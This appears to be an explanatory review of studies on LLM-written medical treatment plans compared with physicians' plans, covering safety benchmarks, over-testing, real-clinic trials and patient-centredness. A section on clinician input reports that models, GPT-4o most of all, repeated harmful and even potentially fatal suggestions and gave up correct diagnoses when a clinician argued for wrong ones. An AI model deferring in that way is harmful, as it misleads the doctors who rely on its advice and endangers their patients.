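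His example of excessive testing is better. In the Science paper, o1-preview also chose tests for published hospital cases, and doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of them. For one patient, who turned out to have Crohn's disease, the model listed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and four specialist consultations. The graders still rated the list "helpful", one step below full marks, although a real patient would have to undergo those tests and someone would have to pay for them.

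Thoroughness is useful in a written plan because a nurse or another doctor can't act on a thought that the first doctor never wrote down. To test judgement separately from thoroughness, researchers could limit each plan to the five most important actions or subtract points for unnecessary tests. The AMIE trial came closer to this because specialists judged whether each plan contained inappropriate tests. This was one of the few questions on which the PCPs sometimes scored higher than AMIE.

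### Newer models

Most of these results describe models that few people still use, and newer ones may need less help. When Liévin and colleagues gave the later Gemini 2.5 Flash the extra steps that had improved AMIE's questioning of patients, they found little or no further benefit, although the patients were simulated and scored by an AI judge. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did about as well as AMIE on the drug questions, but they were given the right drug label, while AMIE had to find it.

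In September 2026, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* compared physicians with four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a specialised medical system, on about 150 primary care cases. The scores below are out of 100.

| Who wrote the plan | Diagnostic tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
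| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Every model scored higher than the physicians, but the margins varied widely. On initial treatment, Anthropic's Opus was 25 points ahead of the physicians, while Gemini was less than 2 points ahead, which could easily be chance. The specialised system did no better than Opus, just as Dermflow's plans for skin disease had done no better than those of an ordinary Claude model. The physicians' plans received ratings across the whole five-category scale, while the three best systems' plans were mostly rated in the top two categories. Some physicians' plans were therefore probably as good as the models', and weaker ones pulled down the average. The researchers describe this scale as exploratory, so the exact gaps need confirming.

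*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), from the same month, also compared models with physicians and looked for unnecessary care. Both decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a doctor in person, or needed medical resources. Most of the models were about as accurate as the physicians on the standard cases. But most also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and several recommended self-care much less often.

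## Do the results hold for real patients?

AMIE's lead over general doctors disappeared when researchers tested the system on real patients at a Boston clinic. Raters judged its plans about as good overall as those of the doctors who saw the patients, but less practical and less cost-effective. In a virtual urgent care clinic, a different kind of AI system scored higher than the doctors, but the raters knew which advice came from the AI. Neither study measured whether patients got better.

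### The Boston clinic

From April to November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues invited patients with an upcoming urgent care visit at a large primary care practice to chat with AMIE first. One hundred patients did, up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about the complaint, suggested possible diagnoses and, if the patient wanted, listed next steps to discuss with the doctor. It also wrote a full treatment plan, which only the researchers saw. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than the one in the trial with actors. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chats had become slow, so the results come from both models.

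A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or if AMIE's advice might cause harm. No chat had to be stopped. The preprint mentions three chats in which the physician spoke up, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The study has since appeared in The Lancet, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

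The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, didn't have a computer, or didn't speak English as their main language. Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. None of them went on to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognised a patient who needed it.

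### How big were the differences?

Two patients didn't attend their appointments, which left 98. Three internists (specialists in adult medicine) rated each patient's two plans from 1 to 5 on four questions, and the study used the median of their ratings for each question. The averages below are new calculations from the published counts.

| | AMIE, average | Doctors, average | AMIE plans rated 4 or 5 | Doctors' plans rated 4 or 5 | Reported p-value |
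|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 4.44 | 4.69 | 81 of 98 | 92 of 98 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 4.79 | 4.84 | 91 of 98 | 93 of 98 | 1.0 |
| Practicality | 4.66 | 4.93 | 92 of 98 | 98 of 98 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 4.48 | 4.85 | 83 of 98 | 95 of 98 | 0.004 |

The doctors scored higher than AMIE on all four questions, by less than half a point each time. Most of AMIE's plans got full marks for practicality. But AMIE received 12 unfavourable ratings across the four questions, two of them for safety, while the doctors received none.

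AMIE scored 23 percentage points higher than the doctors on appropriateness at the first visit when the patients were actors, but 11 points lower with the real patients in Boston. The size of this change means little because the two trials used different scales and raters. A change in the doctors' favor makes sense, though, because the Boston doctors saw their patients in person or by video instead of typing to them.

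The internists also compared the two plans for each patient side by side. They preferred the doctor's plan for 26 patients and AMIE's for 25, and called the other 47 equal. Oddly, the doctors won on every separate question but not on this one. Perhaps the raters cared little about cost when they judged overall quality. Taking the median also hides disagreement. If one internist preferred AMIE's plan, another preferred the doctor's and the third saw no difference, the patient counted as a tie.

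### Why were AMIE's plans less practical?

Brodeur and colleagues give no examples of impractical plans. The lowest rating on their scale was for a plan that the clinic's own health system couldn't easily carry out. They think AMIE was rated lower because it had less information about the patient. Its first-choice diagnosis matched the final one in only 56% of cases, although the right diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 90%. It is reasonable to propose more tests when the diagnosis is less certain.

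Suppose a patient has had a cough for a week. A doctor who listens to her chest and hears nothing unusual may tell her to rest and come back if it gets worse. AMIE can't listen to her chest, so it has more reason to suggest an X-ray. The X-ray would be sensible based on her messages alone, but poor value after a normal chest exam.

Missing information may not be the whole explanation, because other models also order many tests. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* describes a 2026 study in which 24 AI systems wrote plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. At Medicare prices, the tests and referrals in the AI plans averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans. In two-thirds of visits, the doctor ordered no tests but the AI systems recommended some, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine were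 no more conservative than general chatbots.

Telling the systems to watch costs narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so better prompting seems to solve only part of the problem. The rest could be due to missing information, since these systems also worked from notes and couldn't examine anyone. A cheaper plan isn't always better, because some of the extra tests might have found something. We can't tell how many from the prices alone.

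### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "equally good"

The doctors led by 0.26 points on appropriateness and by 0.27 on practicality. Only the practicality gap was statistically significant, because a significance test compares the size of a gap with how much the scores vary. Nearly every doctor's plan got a 5 for practicality, while scores for appropriateness varied more.

The researchers also corrected for having asked five questions (the four in the table and one about the diagnoses), because running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The usual method, a Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by five, up to a maximum of 1. The reported p-values seem to include this correction, since that would explain the 1.0 for safety. If so, the p-value for appropriateness was about 0.02 before the correction and would have counted as significant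 on its own.

This correction is good practice for researchers who want to avoid reporting a difference that doesn't exist. But a hospital deciding whether AMIE's plans are as good as its doctors' is more concerned about missing a real difference, and the correction makes that more likely.

A confidence interval is more informative. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the rough 95% intervals for the doctors' lead are

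appropriateness: 0.26 ± 0.21, or 0.05 to 0.46

safety: 0.05 ± 0.16, or −0.11 to 0.21

Showing equivalence, like showing non-inferiority, requires a margin, and for equivalence the whole confidence interval must lie within it. With a margin of a quarter of a point, AMIE would be shown equivalent on safety but not on appropriateness. With a margin of a tenth of a point, it would not be shown equivalent on either. The researchers needed to choose the margin before the study began, because anyone choosing it now can see which margin gives the answer they want.

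Brodeur and colleagues designed the study to test whether patients could safely chat with AMIE before a visit, and chose 100 patients because the clinic could manage that many. That number is reasonable for a feasibility study but too small for comparing plans. If the doctors' plans truly scored a quarter of a point higher on appropriateness, a study of this size with this correction would miss the difference about half the time. Narrowing the safety interval to ±0.1 points would take roughly 240 patients.

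Even then, the plans could be good on average even if a few would seriously injure the patient. If one plan in 200 were that dangerous, most samples of 98 plans wouldn't include one.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The doctors met the patient, had access to AMIE's chat, and could read the medical record, which AMIE couldn't. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits and said they had been able to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before 44 of them. In 57% of those 44 visits, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. So the study didn't compare AMIE with unaided doctors. If AMIE prompted a doctor to ask about something important, any resulting improvement in the plan counted in the doctor's favor.

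The raters were closer to the doctors too. All eight co-authored the study, and six worked at the same hospital. They were well placed to know what the clinic could carry out, but they probably shared some of the doctors' habits, as the Indian dermatologists who rated one another's plans may have.

Other features of the study helped AMIE. The doctors got no credit for advice missing from their charts. Gemini also rewrote every plan as two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps of 10 to 20 words each. The prompt prohibited adding or removing anything, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of steps. Gemini had to write two diagnostic steps even if a doctor ordered no tests, and had to fit AMIE's tests into two steps even if it ordered seven. Both changes would make the plans look more alike, so the real difference in cost may be larger than the difference in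 scores reflects.

The researchers checked 30 of AMIE's rewritten outputs and 30 of the doctors' for changes that mattered clinically. They found three in AMIE's and none in the doctors'. Those three changes could have made AMIE's plans look better or worse.

The blinding was also weaker than the reported figure implies. The raters correctly guessed who wrote what in 59% of all cases, but in 16% they made no guess. When they did guess, they were right about 70% of the time. The study doesn't show whether recognising AMIE made the raters harsher or kinder.

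AMIE was probably at a disadvantage overall, mainly because it knew much less about the patients. Access to the medical record might make its plans more practical, but nobody has tested that here.

### A clinic where the AI scored higher

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of 461 video visits made in June and July 2024 to an urgent care service run with the Cedars-Sinai hospital system. The patients had coughs, urinary infections, sore eyes and similar complaints. Before each visit, software from the company K Health asked the patient about 25 questions, checked their medical record, and suggested a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals.

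This software combines several machine-learning models, trained on records from a large telehealth clinic, with rules based on guidelines. It isn't an LLM, and it chooses from set options instead of writing free text, so its results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT or AMIE would do in the same clinic.

Four experienced physicians scored the AI's advice and the doctor's decisions.

| Rating | AI | Doctors |
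|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor in 11.3%, and the rest were ties. Urinary symptoms made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI's net wins, as calculated from the published figures. For respiratory symptoms, the most common complaint, the AI won 15.9% of visits and the doctors 11.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

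The comparison favoured the AI in several ways. The raters knew which advice came from the AI, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the scoring. The raters also defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, which the software had built into its rules. The study left out 133 visits in which the software had withheld its advice because it couldn't determine whether the patient needed an emergency department, so the results cover only visits where the AI was fairly confident.

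The raters agreed well (kappa 0.756), but only after meeting to discuss the hardest cases. More than half of the visits where the AI and the doctor made different decisions needed a third rater. The doctors may also have read the AI's advice, as in Boston, although they had to scroll down to find it and nobody recorded whether they did.

The raters' reasons help explain why the two studies came out differently. Zeltzer and colleagues report that doctors most often lost marks for skipping a useful test or treating without one, for example when they ordered no urine culture for a patient with repeated urinary infections. In Boston, raters could mark a plan down for using too many resources. An AI that orders tests readily will therefore do well with the first group of raters and badly with the second.

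Both studies suggest that seeing the patient matters. In the virtual clinic, doctors did better when patients changed their answers between the questionnaire and the call, or when the camera showed something the questionnaire had missed, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. They were also less likely to send healthy young people with COVID-19 to an emergency department unnecessarily. A system that relies only on patients' answers would probably have even more trouble with a rash.

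### Did anyone get better?

Raters' preferences don't show which plan works. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) came closer to testing this by comparing patients' outcomes across 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an LLM adviser called AI Consult. The researchers phoned patients afterwards to ask how they were and found no significant difference between the groups.

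With 39,849 visits, the study would probably have detected a large average effect, but it might have missed a small one. The researchers assigned the tool to groups rather than individual patients, and patients in the same group tend to have similar results, so the visits provide less information than the same number of independent visits would. Most people who see a primary care clinician for a minor illness also recover regardless of the treatment plan, so better advice can do little to improve their results. The clinicians still made the decisions, so the study didn't test treatment based on a model's plan alone.

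Outcomes are hard to link to a model's advice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that many things besides the advice affect the measures that matter most to patients, such as the death rate, while measures that clearly reflect the advice may matter less. In the liver cancer records that Yang and colleagues studied, for example, the patients' fitness could explain the longer survival. Random assignment deals with this by spreading the fitter patients evenly between the groups.

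None of the dermatology studies of LLMs described earlier treated patients according to a model's plan and followed the results. Dermatology would suit such a trial because eczema and psoriasis often change visibly within weeks, and dermatologists who don't know which plan a patient followed could score photographs taken before and after treatment. Randomising whole clinics would be better than randomising single patients, since a doctor who has read the model's plans for some patients may start to treat the others differently. For safety, a dermatologist could veto any plan before the patient received it. The researchers should also count vetoes as an outcome, because a model whose plans work well only after a doctor has rejected one in ten isn't ready to work alone.

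## How often could a model's plan harm the patient?

In the study that measured potential harm most directly, the safest AI system made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, and the least safe did so in 24.6%. More than four in five severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. The harms are only potential because no patient followed the plans. A doctor might catch some errors before they reach a patient, but models also often repeat doctors' bad suggestions.

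### How an average hides a dangerous plan

Here is a constructed example. Model A writes 100 safe, unremarkable plans, and each scores 4.2 out of 5. Model B writes 95 excellent plans that score 4.5 and five that could kill the patient, which score 1. Model B's average is

(95 × 4.5 + 5 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.33

so a study that reported only averages would rank Model B first.

Small studies can also miss dangerous plans. If reviewers find none among n plans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The Boston raters gave none of the 98 plans written by doctors an unfavourable mark for safety, but the true rate of dangerous plans could still be as high as about 3%. The two models in Sengupta and Panda's dermatology study wrote only ten plans in total. Even if a pharmacist had checked all ten and found them safe, up to about a quarter of such plans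 could be dangerous.

### How Wu and colleagues count harm

NOHARM, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, avoids this problem by looking for specific errors. They started with 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford and kept 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply. Three physicians picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance, and any specialist who reviewed a case could veto it. The final set has ten cases in each of ten specialties. Most of the patients weren't very ill, but their problems had puzzled a primary care doctor, so the results may not apply to hospital patients or to simple complaints.

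The researchers listed what a doctor might do in each case by asking eight LLMs for good and bad suggestions, then condensing the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions. An action that none of the eight models suggested may be missing from the list, in which case no system loses marks for leaving it out.

A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, gave 12,747 ratings, three for each action. They used the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm, and ignored cost. The researchers were cautious about calling an error severe, and did so only if all three raters agreed. However, the grading program often overlooked actions that a plan only implied, which would inflate the number of omissions.

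The main score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Both measures weight each action by the harm at stake, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Omitting one could cause severe harm, omitting either of two others could cause moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining four could cause mild harm. The weights total 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A plan that omits only the most important action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, while a plan that omits all four actions with a weight of 1 has a recall of 40/44, or 91%.

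F1 is an average, so a model can score high and still write a few terrible plans. The share of cases with at least one severe error measures safety more directly.

### How the systems compared

The latest version of the study, from July 2026, covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The researchers presented each case in its original form and in ten altered versions, to see whether a system's advice stayed the same.

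| System | Cases with a potentially severe error |
|---|---|
| Safest clinical tool | 2.9% |
| Least safe clinical tool | 5.4% |
| Safest general-purpose LLM | 8.9% |
| Least safe general-purpose LLM | 24.6% |
| "Do nothing" | 37% |

According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), the safest tool was the company's own product, LiSA. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that none of the differences between the clinical tools was statistically significant, so the result gives little reason to choose LiSA over the other three. Based on the correlations that Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 altered versions provide only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent cases, because a system that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others.

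The companies argued about the ranking, and OpenEvidence's chief executive objected that a competitor, Doximity, had been allowed a retest (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*).

The clinical tools' lead over the general-purpose LLMs is more convincing because it was statistically significant, but it may not hold for other kinds of questions. Palmer also reports that a team at NYU had found the opposite a month earlier, using exam questions, chat conversations and questions from its own doctors.

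Even the least safe LLM did better than "do nothing", which meant reassuring the patient without any test or treatment. This is a low standard, because these patients' doctors were already concerned enough to ask a specialist, and no one was suggesting that the patients go without tests or treatment.

Whether a model's plans appear safer than doing nothing also depends on whether the researchers count errors or patients. In an earlier version of the study, from December 2025, the two worst models (o4 mini and GPT-4o mini) each made about 40 severe errors across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing, so doing nothing was safer by that count. But those 29 errors affected about 29 patients, while no model made severe errors in more than about 22 cases. The worst models made more errors in fewer patients because some patients would have faced several.

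The rates in the table combine all ten specialties. Only ten of the 100 cases came from dermatology, too few to estimate a separate rate reliably. If a model made a severe error in one of those ten, its true rate of severe errors in dermatology could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

### What do the plans leave out?

One of the allergy cases shows how a plan that looks careful can miss something important. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her skin turned blue, and her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable. She recovered and wanted to continue treatment. Her doctor asked whether it was safe to give her the next dose, which was due in two weeks.

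GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist before giving any more, and referring her urgently to an allergist. It also recommended blood tests to look for lasting damage and listed symptoms for which she should go to an emergency department. The grading program found no errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose, with protective drugs beforehand, a slow infusion, vital-sign checks every 15 minutes, and a warning to the patient that a second reaction could be worse. In the shortened version that Wu and colleagues publish, the plan doesn't mention the oncologist, an allergist or blood tests, and it calls for extra care after the earlier reaction when treatment should have stopped. A busy doctor might still find the plan thorough, because most of it is about safety. A rater who cared mainly about the patient's wishes might prefer it.

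Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the models' severe errors in the July version and 76.6% in the December one. Part of this is due to the benchmark's design, because the cases offered more opportunities to leave out something vital than to recommend something very harmful. In December, a program that picked actions at random made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission, which was still clearly lower than the models' share.

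Caution is harder to judge because a model that recommends very little will seldom suggest anything dangerous but will often leave out something it should include. In the December version, the safest models fell between the most and least restrained. When a prompt encouraged the models to recommend more, the restrained GPT-5 became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, became less safe.

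Telling a model to be careful may therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai in which short safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, with improvement in 19 of them. Before using such a reminder for treatment plans, a hospital should check that it doesn't also make the model leave out referrals or blood tests.

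### Are doctors safer?

For the December version, Wu and colleagues had ten internists write plans for 30 of the cases, using any references except AI. The best LLM scored 9.7 points higher than the internists on a 100-point safety scale (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 12.5), but the internists scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The best model's lead is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked it from more than 30 systems after seeing the scores.

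The July version replaced this comparison with a randomised trial of 101 fully qualified generalists. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they wanted, including AI. Every doctor worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between doctors couldn't make one condition look better than another.

The doctors wrote better plans with AI, but Palmer reports that they could have improved more, because they often ignored its good advice. They sent the model an average of 1.8 messages per case when they used it, and those who sent more did no better.

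Wu and colleagues calculated how the plans would have scored if each doctor had kept their own ideas and added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations. These combined plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4's recommendations alone, so the doctors must have included useful actions that the model had missed. Earlier trials had left it unclear whether a doctor added anything to a model's plan.

### Can a second model catch the errors?

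A hospital could also have one model check another's plan. In the December version, Wu and colleagues passed a plan from one model to a second, and sometimes a third, with instructions to remove anything harmful. The best three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher for safety than the best single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1). The top team combined Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LiSA.

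The comparison somewhat favours the teams. The researchers compared the five best teams of each size with the five best single models, but they tried far more teams than single models, and the best of a larger group tend to look better by luck alone. In July, they also compared a model that reviewed another model's plan with one that reviewed its own. The outside reviewer did 2.6 points better on average. Which model reviewed the plan last mattered more, so a hospital would gain more from choosing a good final reviewer than from adding a mediocre one.

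### What if the doctor is wrong?

Doctors often tell a model what they think before asking for its opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026) tested how this affected the answers of 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model answered first alone, then again after seeing notes from an expert or from an invented inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. The prompt told the model to do its own analysis either way.

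The expert's notes helped every model. The correct diagnosis appeared on the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of that gain was copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The inexperienced clinician's notes lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro.

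Each model answered every case 20 times. The table shows how many of the clinician's harmful suggestions for next steps each model repeated at least once, which is the more worrying result for treatment plans.

| Model | Mild harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Possible death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
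| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with a total of 27 suggestions, of which GPT-4o repeated 21 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated three. The clinician probably had little effect on Gemini's figures. On average, Gemini's answers overlapped with the harmful suggestions only slightly more after it had seen them, so it would have made most of those suggestions occasionally anyway.

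The same thing could easily happen in dermatology. A general doctor might tell a model that a dark spot is a harmless keratosis and propose freezing it off. If the spot is actually a melanoma and the model's plan follows that proposal, the freezing could destroy it before anyone has taken a biopsy.

Arguing with a model isn't a reliable way to test its advice. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The GPT-5 versions that reasoned before answering rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but they accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time.

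One of two remedies the researchers tried was to keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 answers. Averaged over all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. But it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful suggestions, which is a serious drawback if most severe harm comes from omissions.

The other remedy was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure or inexperienced. This largely stopped three models from consistently repeating suggestions that could do mild or moderate harm, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal ones. Asking the model before telling it what the clinician thinks, as the trial by Everett and colleagues also suggested, avoids the problem and takes no extra effort.

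### Would someone catch the error in time?

One objection to all these figures is that a model's plan can't harm a patient unless a doctor acts on it, and even then a pharmacist may query the prescription or the patient may refuse. Wu and colleagues partly accept this, saying that their harm rates describe a selected set of cases and shouldn't be read as the rate of injuries in a clinic.

The doctors in their trial didn't just copy what GPT-5.4 wrote, but doctors who ignore good advice may not notice bad advice. The researchers compared the good suggestions that each side made and the other missed, so their comparison doesn't show how many dangerous suggestions the doctors rejected. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors' answers got worse after a model's second opinion, so checking sometimes fails. Wu and colleagues also warn that doctors may check less carefully as models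 improve, because they have little reason to expect an error from a tool that is nearly always right.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than bad recommendations. A pharmacist can spot a dangerous dose on a prescription, but usually can't tell that a doctor should have ordered a biopsy. In another constructed example, 80 of 100 severe errors are omissions. If doctors and pharmacists caught 90% of the bad recommendations and half of the omissions, they would miss 42 errors, 40 of them omissions.

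An omission does no harm, however, if the doctor would have ordered the test anyway. The doctors in the randomised trial did include good actions that GPT-5.4 had left out, so this objection partly holds when a doctor writes the plan and uses the model for ideas. It is weaker when a doctor only signs the model's plan, and it does not hold when patients ask a chatbot directly and follow its advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a study in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe.

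Researchers could directly measure the share of errors that doctors and pharmacists catch by planting known errors of both kinds in models' plans and giving them the plans during ordinary work. Researchers would need to tell participants beforehand that some plans might contain errors. That could make participants more alert than usual, so they might catch more errors than they normally would.

### Can models do the safety review?

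Some researchers want models, rather than physicians, to look for harm. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had Ministral-14B, a small model, answer 3,000 medical exam and research questions. Five small models then scored every answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and needless cost. The system took the median score for each kind and flagged the answer as critical if any median reached 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of answers to American licensing exam questions, 9.0% of answers to Indian entrance exam questions and 2.9% of answers to questions about research papers.

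The five models on the jury gave very different scores. Gemma 3's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average, while Qwen 2.5's scores for false information were less than half the average. Using the median score limits the effect of one outlier, but it can't correct an error that most of the models share. Ministral-14B also helped score its own answers, and it was one of the two models whose score most often decided the result. Since some models score their own answers more favourably, this may have made the jury too lenient.

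Physicians would have to rate the same answers to establish whether a flagged answer would hurt a patient, because comparing jurors with one another can't show this. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa recommend a formal study with clinicians and ethicists to check the weights they gave the seven kinds of harm, but these weights affect only the overall score, not which answers the jury flags.

Wu and colleagues also use a model for grading, but they compared its marks with people's and found that the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Their grader's task is also easier, because physicians have already listed what each plan should contain. The jurors receive only the question, the answer and a description of one kind of harm, so they have to detect vital omissions without such a list.

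## Are the plans patient-centred?

Few researchers have measured whether a model's plan suits what the patient wants. In AMIE's trial with actors, both the actors and the specialists usually rated AMIE at least as high as the general doctors on features such as shared decision-making. But when two research groups changed what the patient wanted, the models' advice changed only modestly. Neither group focused on skin disease.

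A plan is patient-centred if it fits the patient's wishes, fears, life plans and means, and if the patient had a real say in it. A kind tone doesn't make a plan patient-centred, because a kind doctor can still prescribe a drug that the patient won't take.

### Two patients with skin disease

The man with psoriasis in Sengupta and Panda's study is hesitant about injections but might still accept them. He may be afraid of needles, doubt that he could inject himself, or worry about side effects. If needles are the problem, a tablet may suit him better even if it clears less of his skin. If he only dislikes injecting himself, a nurse could do it, and some injected biologics need just one dose every three months after the first few. A patient-centred plan would start with his reasons, compare a tablet with an injection, and set a date to reconsider if the first choice fails. The plan also has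 to be safe for his heart. Ciclosporin, for example, comes as a capsule but can raise blood pressure.

The woman with acne wants to conceive soon. Ruling out isotretinoin while she is trying is basic safety, and any competent plan would do it. Doctors often treat her kind of acne with the contraceptive pill, which would prevent the pregnancy she wants, or with spironolactone, which they avoid in pregnancy. Milder options such as azelaic acid remain, but they work slowly. She might accept that, or she might prefer to postpone pregnancy for several months, take isotretinoin with reliable contraception, and start trying a month after the last dose. Nobody can reliably choose between these for her without asking how much the acne bothers her and how long she is willing to wait, especially as her hormonal condition may already make it harder to conceive.

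Plans of two or three sentences had little room for any of this. The study's single overall score also can't show whose plans served these two patients best.

### Kindness and satisfaction

Researchers have studied the tone of chatbots' answers much more than whether their plans fit the patient. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals, nearly always in writing. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the professionals. The average gap was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale.

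Both exceptions came from dermatology. In one, dermatologists used more empathic language overall than Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. In the other, physicians rated dermatologists' answers as more empathic than ChatGPT-3.5's, and raters without medical training tended to do the same. Two studies of old models aren't enough to show that dermatology is different.

The raters in these studies were observers, not the patients who had asked the questions. They also didn't know which answers came from a machine, and that may matter. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online emotional support in which AI-assisted replies seemed more empathic only until users learned that AI had helped write them. Most importantly, an empathy score doesn't measure whether a plan suits the patient. A warm message recommending the contraceptive pill to the woman with acne could still score well.

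Dermatology patients have also rated models' answers. Robinson, Belzberg and colleagues (2025), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence large language model-generated responses*, asked 55 Mohs surgery patients to compare answers to four common questions about the operation. The answers came from ChatGPT-4, Gemini and the website of the surgeons' professional society, and the patients didn't know which was which. On a three-point scale, satisfaction averaged 2.74 for ChatGPT, 2.75 for Gemini and 2.36 for the society's website. But all three sources gave general information rather than plans for particular patients.

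In *The double-edged sword of generative AI in dermatology* (2026), patients who had recently used generative AI to learn about their skin were more satisfied with communication than those who hadn't, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much empathy they perceived. The patients chose whether to use AI, so this is weak evidence that it caused the higher satisfaction.

Patients may judge treatment advice differently from general information. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients rated answers from ChatGPT and from bowel specialists about equally overall, but preferred the specialists' answers about treatment (4.54 against 4.21). Their comments suggest they liked the specialists' brevity and focus. The difference in treatment ratings was barely significant (p = 0.040) and one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

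### What actors and patients thought of AMIE

Palepu and colleagues came closest to measuring patient-centredness in a full consultation. Two of their ten features of management reasoning match the definition well: weighing the patient's preferences, constraints and values, and sharing the decision. For each of three visits, the specialists rated all ten features and the actors rated seven, which gave 51 sets of comparisons. For each set, the researchers counted how often AMIE got the higher rating and how often the PCP did.

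| Result | Median across the 51 sets | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE rated higher | 42% | 29% to 50% |
| PCP rated higher | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Tie, or a rating missing | 50% | 41% to 68% |

When the ratings differed, AMIE's was higher about five times out of six. The 51 sets are not fully independent, because they all come from the same 100 scenarios, and a rater who liked a consultation would probably rate it higher on several features. The percentages also don't show how large the differences were, since "excellent" against "good" counts the same as "excellent" against "poor".

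The form that AMIE and the doctors filled in after each visit may have given AMIE an advantage. It included questions about other acceptable plans, competing priorities, costs and side effects, and the specialists read the answers. A model can write long answers in seconds, while a doctor who has considered the same things may type only one line.

An actor playing a patient can judge whether someone asked about a fear of surgery and took the answer seriously. But the fear is scripted and the actor won't have the operation, so actors are better judges of the conversation than of whether the plan would suit a real patient.

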